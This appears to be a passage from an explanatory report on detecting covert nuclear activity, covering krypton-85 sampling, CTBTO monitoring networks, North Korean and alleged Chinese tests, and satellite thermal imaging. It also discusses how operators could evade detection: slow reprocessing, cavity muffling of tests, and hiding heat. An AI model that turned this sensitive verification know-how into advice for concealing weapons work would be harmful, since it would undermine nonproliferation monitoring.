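Slow release shrinks the area further. A plant that takes a year to separate 8 kg of plutonium gives off about 0.3 TBq a day, and one day's release could raise the air to the threshold over at most 2,200 square km. The average area where a sample would stand out from the background is smaller still in the simulations Schoeppner reports. He calls this area the footprint.

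| Time taken to separate 8 kg | Average footprint today | Footprint 30 years after all declared releases end |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 850 sq km | 18,000 sq km |
| A month | 23,000 sq km | 275,000 sq km |
| A week | 120,000 sq km | 1,200,000 sq km |

A plant that works 50 times faster has a footprint about 140 times larger. It finishes sooner, which leaves less time to find it, but the larger footprint more than makes up for this. A country can therefore hide a plant more easily by running it slowly.

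The last column shows how much of the difficulty comes from krypton already in the air. Today's counters can measure concentrations as low as 0.001 to 0.01 Bq per cubic meter. Without that background, a threshold of 0.01 Bq per cubic meter would extend the ideal area for 112 TBq from 800,000 to about 11 million square km, which is larger than China.

### Simulating where the gas goes

The background level is hard to subtract because it rises whenever the wind brings fresh gas from a working plant. Analysts use atmospheric transport models, which simulate how winds carry and dilute a gas, to work out which peaks have an innocent source. They can also run the models backward from a sample to see where the air came from.

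A box model divides the atmosphere into fixed boxes and calculates the flow between them. It can follow krypton around the world for decades, but it immediately spreads the gas from a single chimney over a whole box. A particle model follows large numbers of simulated particles carried by the wind. It represents a narrow plume better, but needs more computing the longer the simulated period. Roß used a box model for the global background from 1971 to 2006 and a particle model for hypothetical secret plants.

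Small errors in these models matter because the 0.14 Bq that investigators look for is only about a tenth of the background. An earlier simulation lost 60 percent of its krypton over the period it covered. In early tests, Roß's own box model gained about 4 percent a year and produced negative concentrations in places, so he had to rewrite parts of it. His final results agreed well with measurements at most stations, but not at those very close to a plant.

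Roß then simulated six-hour releases to see how long they would remain detectable if inspectors could sample near the densest part of the plume. A release of 3.2 TBq, which he equates with about 160 grams of plutonium, usually remained detectable for a day after it ended. Some plumes in the Southern Hemisphere stayed detectable for thousands of kilometers. But inspectors would need to know roughly where the gas had come from before they could predict where to fly.

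### Civil plants as cover

France's La Hague plant, which reprocesses fuel from power stations, released about 226,000 TBq of krypton-85 in 2010. At that rate, the plant releases as much in a little over four hours as a secret plant would in separating 8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium.

Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker (2015), in *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*, simulated a year of releases from the ten plants then operating. On 40 percent of the world's land, recent emissions pushed the variation in krypton to more than 10 percent above the baseline, their threshold for detecting a plant. A hypothetical secret plant in central France had no visible effect on the map. One on the American Great Plains, with no other plant nearby, would probably also have gone undetected, because strong, steady winds thinned its plume.

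Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, concluded that a search could realistically detect only plants separating at least 8 kg of plutonium a week. They also judged a fixed network too costly because it would need hundreds of stations about 300 km apart, whereas 40 stations are enough to monitor the whole world for xenon from nuclear explosions. They preferred collecting air samples at random locations, which also prevents an operator from timing releases to miss a known station.

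Two years later, Schoeppner's report was more hopeful. It estimated that about 50 random samples a day would give a 90 percent chance of detecting a plant that separates 8 kg of plutonium a month somewhere in 10 million square km, roughly the area of the United States.

The physics had not changed, since the report used footprints from the 2016 calculations. But the 2016 paper dealt with a search of the whole world, and the newer estimate covers one region. Sampling all the world's land at the same density would take about 750 samples a day. The newer estimate also assumes a moderately variable background and a search that lasts as long as the plant needs to separate 8 kg of plutonium, so 50 samples a day add up to 1,500 over a month. Europe also covers about 10 million square km, but Schoeppner considered the method virtually impossible there while La Hague and Britain's Sellafield, which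 stopped reprocessing in 2022, were running.

The formula behind these numbers appears in Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East*. If the footprint has area a, the region has area A, and aircraft take n samples a day for d days, the chance of at least one detection is

P = 1 − (1 − a/A)^(nd)

For a footprint of 23,000 square km in a region of 10 million square km, a 90 percent chance of detection takes about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner's estimate of 50 a day is probably higher because it is for the Northern Hemisphere, where the background varies more, while the footprint is a worldwide average. For a plant that needs a year to separate 8 kg of plutonium, he estimates 150 samples a day, or almost 55,000 over the year.

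False alarms are a bigger problem than these totals suggest. In the Middle East study, a sample counts as elevated if it is two standard deviations above normal. If the background followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of clean samples would exceed that threshold by chance. A month of sampling would then produce about 34 false alarms, against an average of two or three genuine detections if a plant existed. The Tsukuba threshold would cut the false alarms to fewer than one, but it would shrink the footprint and require more samples. If La Hague published its daily releases, analysts could explain some of the peaks.

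The logistics are also demanding. Aircraft would have to descend to within a kilometer or two of the ground for every sample, with permission from the countries below. Each of today's laboratory counters handles two to six samples a day, so analyzing 50 samples in a day would take 9 to 25 counters. Newer instruments, which use lasers to trap and count individual krypton atoms, need only a liter or two of air and a few hours per sample.

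The IAEA has not taken up the idea. Its rules allow sampling over wide areas only if its governing board approves. Roß reports that in 2005 a meeting of technical experts advised the agency to "not pursue long range detection of noble gases," citing high costs and a low probability of definitive detection. Ending civil reprocessing would do more than any new instrument to make such monitoring practical. Schoeppner estimates that 30 years after reprocessing ended, a search would need only about a tenth as many samples.

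### Dimona and Yongbyon

Krypton-85 is much more useful when investigators already know where the plant is. Schoeppner examined two sites without international inspectors, Dimona in Israel and Yongbyon in North Korea, to see whether outside stations could confirm that reprocessing had stopped.

For Dimona, he assumed a steady output of 18 kg of plutonium a year. A detector in southwestern Jordan would register the gas on about 10 percent of days. Two or three stations in the most common wind directions would give nearly constant coverage, but they would need to be close to the plant, preferably inside Israel. Releasing the gas in batches would make it easier to detect on release days.

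Yongbyon is harder to monitor from abroad because the terrain and winds keep its plumes near the site. Schoeppner found that detection outside North Korea was unlikely unless the plant separated about 8 kg of plutonium a week, far more than its reactor could supply. A detector would work better in Pyongyang, about 100 km away. If the plant separated 8 kg every two months, a detector there would register the gas on about 15 percent of the days when the plant released it. North Korea takes four to six months to reprocess a full reactor core, so daily sampling in Pyongyang would detect the gas on roughly 18 to 27 days.

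In the 1990s Russian intelligence installed detection equipment from the CIA in Russia's embassy in Pyongyang to learn whether North Korea was separating plutonium at Yongbyon. Schoeppner says observers have assumed that the equipment measured krypton-85.

Such stations can show that a plant is running, but they cannot measure its output well because the concentration downwind depends heavily on the weather. Nakhleh, Perry and colleagues calculated in *Noble Gas Atmospheric Monitoring at Reprocessing Facilities* that inspectors with access to the stack could use the mix of stable krypton and xenon isotopes there to infer the type of fuel and how heavily the reactor had used it.

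In the cases that Schoeppner and Roß recount, analysts already knew of the plant or the weapons program before they measured its krypton. Neither describes a case in which the gas revealed an unknown plant. Intelligence agencies may have had unpublished successes, since governments release almost nothing about their krypton monitoring.

Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA confirmed in 2011 that it had been a reactor. When Schoeppner wrote in 2018, nobody had identified a plant for separating the reactor's plutonium. Air sampling could not have found such a plant before it began dissolving fuel, which releases the krypton-85.

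## Explosions felt at a distance: seismic, sound and gas monitoring

A nuclear explosion releases its energy all at once, so a tester cannot weaken the signal by working slowly, as the operator of a reprocessing plant can to thin out its krypton. Part of the energy of an underground nuclear explosion travels through the Earth as seismic waves, which reach the far side of the planet in about twenty minutes.

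The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, runs the International Monitoring System to detect violations. The treaty is not in force. According to the CTBTO (2026), 178 states have ratified it, but it still needs nine more ratifications from a list of 44 named states. China, Russia and the United States are among the nine.

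The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. By February 2026 the organization had certified 307 of these 337 facilities.

| Network | Planned stations | What it records | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Vibrations in the ground | Underground explosions |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound too low for people to hear | Explosions in the atmosphere |
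| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Explosions in or just above the sea |
| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also equipped for xenon | Radioactive particles and gas | Showing that an explosion was nuclear |

### How each network works

An underground explosion sends out several types of seismic wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves shake it sideways and travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P waves. Surface waves travel along the top of the crust and arrive last. The delay between the P and S waves grows by roughly one second for every 8 km they travel, so a single station can estimate its distance from the explosion.

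Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometers. A wave from a distant source reaches the sensors one after another, and the order shows which direction it came from. A computer then aligns the recordings in time and adds them, which strengthens the signal relative to the noise. In theory the gain is the square root of the number of sensors, or a factor of four for 16 sensors. The gain is smaller in practice, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026).

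Infrasound fades slowly in air. Warm air and strong winds 40 to 50 km up bend it back toward the ground, so it can travel thousands of kilometers in long hops. Those winds reverse with the seasons, so a station may record explosions well in January and poorly in July. The strongest signal the network has recorded came from the eruption of the Hunga Tonga volcano in the South Pacific in January 2022.

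Eleven stations can cover the oceans because seawater carries sound well. In most oceans, sound travels slowest at a depth of about 1 km, and waves that stray above or below that layer bend back into it, so they can cross an ocean while losing little energy. In 2017, stations near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands recorded sound from the loss of the Argentine submarine *San Juan*, thousands of kilometers away.

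Investigators need fission products to show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion produces similar waves. The radionuclide stations filter particles from the air, and half of them will also collect xenon, mainly to detect underground tests. Each xenon sample is usually collected over 12 or 24 hours and measured for four radioactive isotopes, with half-lives ranging from nine hours to twelve days.

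### From a tremor to a bulletin

All of these data go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Kitov describes how a computer there searches the seismic records by continually comparing the average strength of ground motion over the latest very short period with the average over a longer one. It marks a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. This rule works for a signal of any shape, but it also picks up a lot of local noise. A second program then looks for a place and time that would explain detections at several stations.

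The automatic lists are ready within about half a day. Analysts then discard false events and add missed ones to produce the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which currently takes about ten days. About 60 percent of the events in the bulletin come from the final automatic list, and analysts add the rest. The treaty leaves it to governments, not the CTBTO, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

Many weak events never enter the bulletin. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a regular proportion, so a catalog is incomplete below the magnitude at which it starts to list fewer than expected. Kitov puts that point at about magnitude 4 for a large area of western China and its surroundings. Each whole unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger.

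Seismologists can detect smaller events where they have a recording of an earlier event from the same place. Waves from two neighboring sources travel the same path and arrive with nearly the same shape, so a computer can slide the old recording along the new data until it finds a match. Kitov says this lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten. In earlier trials, analysts using this method found 50 to 70 percent more events that met the bulletin's criteria.

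### Explosion or earthquake

The depth of a seismic event can often rule out a bomb test. Nobody can drill tens of kilometers down, and the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that an event tens of miles down cannot be a test. A shallow depth is much weaker evidence that an event was a test, because many earthquakes are shallow too, and depth is hard to measure near the surface.

Seismologists also tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing P waves with S waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces mainly P waves. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which produces strong S waves. Explosions still produce some S waves, because the rock around them breaks unevenly and some P waves turn into S waves along the way. The path also changes the ratio of P to S waves, so analysts compare the ratio with those of past earthquakes and explosions recorded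 at the same station.

For stronger events, a third test compares two measures of magnitude. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from P waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) comes from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. An earthquake ruptures a larger area over a longer time than an explosion of the same mb, so it produces stronger long-period waves. Selby, Marshall and Bowers (2012) proposed setting an event aside as an earthquake if Ms is greater than mb − 0.64. North Korea's 2009 test had an mb of 4.5, which put the cutoff at 3.86. Its Ms was about 3.6, so it remained a suspected explosion. But its surface waves were stronger than seismologists would have expected from older tests elsewhere, which was one reason for revising the rule.

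Some earthquakes resemble explosions on several of these tests. In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) warn that shallow earthquakes on thrust faults, where one block of rock slides up over another, can look "very explosion-like." They mention an earlier event at Lop Nur, China's test site, that the standard criteria could not clearly identify as an earthquake.

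A strong seismic signal usually lets analysts tell an earthquake from a nuclear test with more confidence. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur resembled those of past earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

### Estimating the yield

The usual formula relating magnitude to yield is

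mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Ringdal, Marshall and Alewine (1992) derived these constants from Soviet tests at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, where the rock is hard and transmits waves well.

The CTBTO gave North Korea's test of 3 September 2017 a magnitude of 6.1, so log10(Y) = (6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.2, and the yield Y is about 160 kilotons. Japan's defense ministry first announced 70 kilotons, then raised its estimate to 120 and then 160 as the CTBTO raised the magnitude. The increase from 6.0 to 6.1 added 40 kilotons.

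Geology matters more. Explosions in Nevada produced magnitudes about 0.4 lower than explosions of the same size at Shagan River, because hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the waves. If North Korea's geology were like Nevada's, the constant would be 4.05 and the 2017 yield would be about 540 kilotons. Seismologists think the North Korean site is much closer to Shagan River, but nobody outside the country has a test of known yield there to calibrate against. Depth adds uncertainty because a deeper explosion of the same size generally produces weaker waves.

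The table compares the formula's results with approximate ranges of published estimates. The higher published figures come partly from allowing for depth and partly from using the US Geological Survey's magnitudes, which are about 0.2 higher than the CTBTO's.

| Test | CTBTO magnitude | Yield by the formula (kilotons) | Published estimates (kilotons) | Xenon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0.5–1 | Yes, in Canada after about two weeks |
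| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2–5 | No |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | 6–16 | Yes, in Japan after 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.9 | 4 | 7–16 | Nothing firmly linked to the test |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | 10–25 | No |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | 100–300 | Traces in South Korea within ten days |

Seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. More than 100 facilities registered the last one within hours, according to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). Xenon gas was detected much less consistently, and bigger bombs were not reliably easier to detect this way. Xenon from the smallest test left a clear trace in Canada, more than 7,000 km away. A larger explosion can squeeze the surrounding rock tightly enough to seal the cracks it makes, trapping the gas.

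In 2013 the gas probably stayed underground for weeks and escaped later, perhaps when workers reopened a tunnel. By then xenon-133 had fallen to about a 1,500th of its original amount, while xenon-131m, which has a longer half-life of 12 days, had fallen only to about a 25th. From the ratio between them, analysts could tell that the gas was roughly the right age for the February explosion, using the same reasoning as Tracerlab's chemists in 1949. But after so long, they could no longer use the ratio to tell whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium.

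Failure to detect xenon is weak evidence that no nuclear test took place. Nobody seriously doubts that the 2009 test was nuclear, because North Korea announced it and the alternative is that it secretly stacked and set off thousands of tons of conventional explosives.

The tests have also made the site harder to monitor. Starr (2026) reports in *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* that they have triggered nearly 1,400 earthquakes since the last explosion, and analysts would have to distinguish any small new test from these earthquakes.

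### Small tests, mine blasts and hospital isotopes

The CTBTO says its network can identify a nuclear explosion of at least about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The formula gives a magnitude of 4.2 for 500 tons, close to the level at which Kitov's catalog becomes incomplete. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, said in April 2026 that it was "way less confident" below 500 tons, Rudaw reported.

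The threshold is lower near known test sites. Péczeli and Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote in a 2020 report that recordings of past tests may let the network detect new ones of a few tons or less (cited in Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

A large underground cavity raises the threshold again, because less of the explosion's energy passes into the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which put the greatest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in salt, and expected 20 to 40 in harder rock. Multiplying the worldwide threshold of 500 tons by 20 to 40 gives 10 to 20 kilotons, but that is an upper limit on what might escape identification. The record factor came from an explosion of less than 400 tons, and nobody has shown the same effect with a bomb fifty times larger. Near a known site with a threshold of 5 tons,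 the same factors give 100 to 200 tons. The academies also thought a country would have difficulty predicting how much a cavity would muffle the explosion, which could still leak gas.

Mining causes a more routine problem, because large mines set off hundreds of tons of explosives at a time. They usually fire the charges in rows, milliseconds apart, which leaves a pattern that seismologists can often recognize. Mine blasts also tend to recur in the same places and at the same times of day.

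Plants that make isotopes for medical scans are also a source of false alarms for the xenon detectors. They irradiate uranium for a few days and dissolve it soon afterward, so the xenon they release is young and can resemble the gas from a bomb. The largest have released around 10 terabecquerels of xenon-133 a day. A one-kiloton explosion produces about 10,000 terabecquerels, so a leak of a thousandth of that would equal one day's release from one of those plants. As with La Hague's krypton, analysts can subtract this background much better when the plants share their release data.

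### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, before the network existed, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern oceans. It belonged to a series that monitored compliance with the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere.

A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice. The shock wave first heats a shell of air until it glows. The opaque shell hides the hotter gas inside and dims as it expands. Once it cools enough to become transparent, the light from inside shines through in a second, longer flash. The timing of the two flashes in 1979 suggested a bomb of 2 or 3 kilotons. All 41 double flashes that Vela satellites had recorded before then came from nuclear tests.

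President Carter's science adviser asked a panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the evidence. In 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors gave brightness readings for the second flash that differed in a way not seen in confirmed tests. A source close to the satellite could explain this, since the sensors would have viewed it differently. The panel suggested sunlight glinting off debris from a tiny meteoroid that had struck the satellite. It also gave weight to the fact that American aircraft had searched for radioactive debris and found none.

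The Naval Research Laboratory, whose chemists had tested rainwater for Soviet debris in 1949, came to the opposite conclusion. It found signals from underwater microphones that fitted an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, between South Africa and Antarctica. The Defense Intelligence Agency also favored a nuclear test as the explanation, but the Ruina panel considered the underwater signals ambiguous.

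Sheep provided the biological evidence, because grazing animals take up iodine from fallout and concentrate it in the thyroid gland. Lester Van Middlesworth, a University of Tennessee physiologist who had measured animal thyroids for decades, found iodine-131 in sheep from southeastern Australia slaughtered in the weeks after the flash. The iodine had to be recent because its half-life is only eight days. De Geer and Wright (2018) worked out that wind and rain could have brought it from the suspected test area, and argued that the iodine and the underwater signals together pointed strongly to a nuclear explosion.

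The meteoroid explanation accounts for the flash but not the sound or the iodine, which would both have to be coincidences. But investigators looked for those two traces after they knew the date, and anyone searching noisy records for a match on a given day has a fair chance of finding one. The evidence for a test still looks stronger than the panel judged, mainly because light, sound and iodine measurements are unlikely to share the same error. It does not show who was responsible, though many analysts suspect Israel, possibly with South African help. Neither country has acknowledged a test.

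### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had muffled its tests to hide them and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

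Floyd replied the same day, in the first of two statements from the CTBTO (2026), that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test. Five days later, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. Floyd's statement did not prove that, because he had also said that the network's detection threshold was about 500 tons, and the alleged test could have been smaller.

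Early searches of public data did not reveal a test either. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, saw no sign of one. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive, and the only event it found in seismic databases was a magnitude 4.1 about 200 km away.

American officials then gave details that made a closer search possible. They said a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, several hundred kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich time. That is more than one unit below the magnitude at which Kitov's catalog becomes incomplete, which explains why the public searches missed it. On 17 February Floyd confirmed that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart." He said these data alone were not enough to determine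 the cause with confidence.

In Geneva on 23 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the event a "probable explosion" after comparing it with past explosions and earthquakes. He said the signals indicated a single blast rather than a typical mining explosion (Tribune Chronicle, *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Two days later, China's foreign ministry again denied the charge and accused Washington of seeking an excuse to resume its own tests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

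NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the signal independently. Liang reports that NORSAR found strong P waves compared with S waves, as an explosion would produce. NORSAR also said that earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute a nuclear test. Ben Dando, a seismologist there, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence," according to Connecticut Public (2026).

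*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an August 2026 paper from the German policy institute SWP, takes the accusation more seriously. It cites a US State Department estimate of 10 tons if there was no muffling, which is reasonable for the magnitude, since the Shagan River formula gives about 5 tons. With muffling by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield would be 200 to 400 tons. The paper argues that such a yield "strongly suggests" a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But the larger yield is calculated by assuming there was a muffled explosion, so it cannot also be evidence for one. Without that assumption, the signal could come from a few tons of ordinary explosives.

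Christopher Wright, who had argued alongside De Geer that the 1979 flash was nuclear, was more doubtful about the alleged Chinese test. He said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking, and that nothing published so far showed that it was an explosion, that it was nuclear, or even that it came from the test site.

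SWP also suggests that the second event was the collapse of a cavity left by the first, and places the source beneath the test site. The coordinates in Floyd's statement are poor evidence for either claim, because they put the two events nearly 60 km apart and both roughly 100 km from the area where China tested until 1996. They do not rule out either claim, however, since locations based on such weak signals could easily be wrong by tens of kilometers.

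Kitov did not know the time of day of the alleged test, so he searched three days of data from the region for matches with old recordings. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, while the bulletin lists only one for the same area and days. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which he thinks points to mines and other industry. The disputed signal also came during those hours.

The public evidence modestly favors an explosion over an earthquake, but it provides almost no indication of whether the explosion was nuclear. American officials may have other intelligence, such as intercepted messages or radioactive gas collected by aircraft, but they have not released any. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, told Science that China's own earthquake network surely has more detailed records, which outsiders mostly cannot use. The treaty would let inspectors visit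 the site, but it is not in force.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in an experiment to help it better detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026).

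## Buildings and heat seen from above

A nuclear explosion lasts a fraction of a second, but a small reactor needs about a year to make enough plutonium for one. Satellites pass over the reactor every few days during that time.

Imaging satellites carry two main kinds of camera. Optical cameras record reflected sunlight and produce ordinary photographs. Thermal infrared cameras record radiation that surfaces emit, mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometers, so they also work at night. These wavelengths are about 20 times longer than those of visible light. Zhang (2000) notes in *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* that a thermal camera would need an aperture 20 times wider to match the detail of an optical camera at the same height.

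By 2015 the sharpest commercial satellite photographs had pixels 31 cm across, according to Pabian's *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015). Thermal images from the American Landsat satellites are free and widely used in published studies, but their pixels are about 100 meters across. South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A satellite has taken thermal images with 5.5-meter pixels since 2015. A British company launched the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024).

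Landsat 8 and 9 together pass over a site about every eight days, but cloud blocks both their visible-light and thermal cameras. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) found about 200 Landsat images of an Ohio enrichment plant from a ten-year period, of which only 50 were usable, or five a year. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness and detect metal fences well, but they do not measure heat.

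### Hot surfaces and large heat sources

A thermal image shows how warm a surface is, which can be a poor guide to how much heat a plant releases. Sunlight can warm an empty site enough to make it look active. Pabian found that a triangle of bare sand at a naval base in California looked much like North Korea's enrichment plant in Landsat images.

A large heat source can also have surfaces that are barely warm. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs 2.4 megajoules, so a cooling tower can remove 25 megawatts of heat by evaporating about 10 kg of water a second. If the top of the tower covers 80 square meters and is 10°C warmer than its surroundings, it raises the average temperature of a 10,000-square-meter Landsat pixel by only 0.08°C. The smallest difference the sensor can detect is 0.5°C.

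Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked for heat from a 60-megawatt research reactor near New York. Zhang reports that they found no convincing sign of it in a Landsat image taken while the reactor was running.

Heat is easier to detect when it goes into a pond or river, because warm water spreads. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, thermal images showed that warm water no longer flowed into the pond shared by the plant's four reactors, which meant that all four had stopped. A reactor releasing 1,000 megawatts needs 2 to 8 square km of cooling pond. By the same proportion, 25 megawatts would warm 5 to 20 hectares, or 5 to 20 Landsat pixels.

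### What analysts look for

No single feature identifies a nuclear site, since each has ordinary explanations.

| Feature | What it may indicate | What else could explain it, or how a builder could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded perimeter | Sensitive work | Any military base has one |
| Cooling towers with vapor | A large heat source that is running | Power stations and chemical plants |
| Warm water or a hole in river ice | A running reactor | Other industry; a long pipe with many holes, laid in deep water, would spread the heat |
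| Melted snow on a roof | Heat inside the building | Offices and workshops |
| Heavy power lines and a switchyard | A large user of electricity | Metal smelters; a builder can bury the cables, as Iraq did at one enrichment site |
| Tall, narrow chimney | Ventilation for radioactive gases | Many ordinary factories |
| Heaps of broken rock (spoil) | Tunneling | Mines and road tunnels; trucks can take the rock elsewhere |

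Combinations of features are more informative than single ones. Zhang studied declassified photographs from Corona, an American spy satellite program whose later images show about as much detail as commercial images with one-meter resolution. At China's Jiuquan reactor, the security fence and chimney were too narrow to see, but the low December sun gave them visible shadows. The site also had six large cooling towers but no coal heaps or high-voltage lines, which a power station would need. A 1971 photograph of the Soviet complex at Tomsk-7 shows vapor rising from the cooling towers of two reactors, which means the reactors were running.

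Snow and ice make an ordinary photograph a rough guide to temperature, with far finer spatial detail than a Landsat thermal image. CSIS Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* reported that in early 2022 the river at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex was frozen except for a semicircle around the reactor's discharge pipe.

### Why making plutonium releases so much heat

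Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, nearly all of which becomes heat. A megawatt-day, or one megawatt sustained for a day, is 8.64 × 10^10 joules, so producing it takes about 2.7 × 10^21 fissions and uses up about a gram of uranium.

Of the two or three neutrons from each fission, one sustains the chain reaction, and others escape or end up in the reactor's materials. In a typical reactor for weapons plutonium, uranium-238 captures enough of the rest to make about 0.85 plutonium atoms per fission, or 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. The heat needed for 8 kg is then

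8,000 g ÷ 0.9 g per megawatt-day ≈ 8,900 megawatt-days

A 25-megawatt reactor takes 356 days to release the heat that comes with making 8 kg of plutonium. At 30 megawatts, the Office of Technology Assessment's figure, a reactor could make that amount in a year even if it were shut down for about ten weeks. An operator could run at 5 megawatts to attract less attention, but making 8 kg would then take almost five years. No reactor design can avoid the heat, because the fissions that supply the neutrons for making plutonium also release heat.

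### When Yongbyon's reactor runs

North Korea's plutonium comes from a reactor at Yongbyon that analysts call the 5 MWe reactor, after its intended electrical output. It produces roughly 20 to 25 megawatts of heat, so it could make 6.6 to 8.2 kg of plutonium if it ran for a year without stopping. Its operators blew up the cooling tower in 2008 during disarmament talks, and the reactor now discharges warm water into the Kuryong River. Inspectors have been absent since 2009, so outsiders depend heavily on satellites.

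*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the think tank CSIS, tested how well heat reveals the reactor's operation. It compared 29 Landsat thermal images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports of when this reactor and a newer one beside it were running. The images showed strong heat in eight months of operation, weak heat in seven others, and none in February 2023, although a photograph three days earlier had shown cooling water flowing. The method clearly detected operation in about half of those months.

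The method gave no false alarms, and the analysts concluded that strong heat probably means a running reactor. But they describe only three months with interruptions, and a method that gave false alarms half the time would still pass three such checks one time in eight. Sun-warmed rocks and sand in the riverbed probably caused one of the hot spots they saw.

Optical images of the discharge pipe have given steadier results. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), by the Washington-based North Korea research group 38 North, reported in January 2025 that the reactor was fully discharging water again after a three-month break. The group's November review found that the reactor had run consistently since then. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) described a photograph, taken over snow on 5 December,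 that showed hot water leaving the cooling system and steam rising from the turbine building. RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) reported that discharge was also visible from January to April 2026.

The exact starting date is less certain. The IAEA judged that the current cycle began in mid-October 2024, about three months before 38 North reported full discharge. At 25 megawatts, the reactor makes about 2 kg of plutonium in three months, a quarter of a significant quantity. Flowing water also doesn't show how much power the reactor is producing. Africanews (2017) reported that when 38 North saw a plume that year, it said the power level was impossible to estimate.

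North Korea may also be trying to hide the heat. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports that the reactor building has looked colder than its surroundings since a renovation in summer 2025, even though cooling water is still flowing, and suggests that workers fitted insulating cladding. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) reported only that the rust and soil on the roof and walls were gone. Cleaning or painting could also have made the building look colder, because a surface looks colder when it reflects more sunlight or emits less infrared. Bernstein calculated that a 5 percent change in how well a roof emits infrared shifts its apparent temperature by 2 to 3°C. The building had also shown no distinct heat in February 2023, before the renovation. Even good cladding would hide little, since most of the reactor's heat leaves in the cooling water.

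Reprocessing the fuel is harder to observe. Zhang says commercial satellites can't see an evident thermal signature from a reprocessing plant, so analysts watch the boilers that supply it with steam. Smoke from Yongbyon's boilers was too irregular in January 2025 to suggest reprocessing was under way, but 38 North thinks a campaign probably took place that summer. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, took periodic steam since January 2026 as a sign that a new Chinese reprocessing plant had started operating.

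### How enrichment became easier to hide

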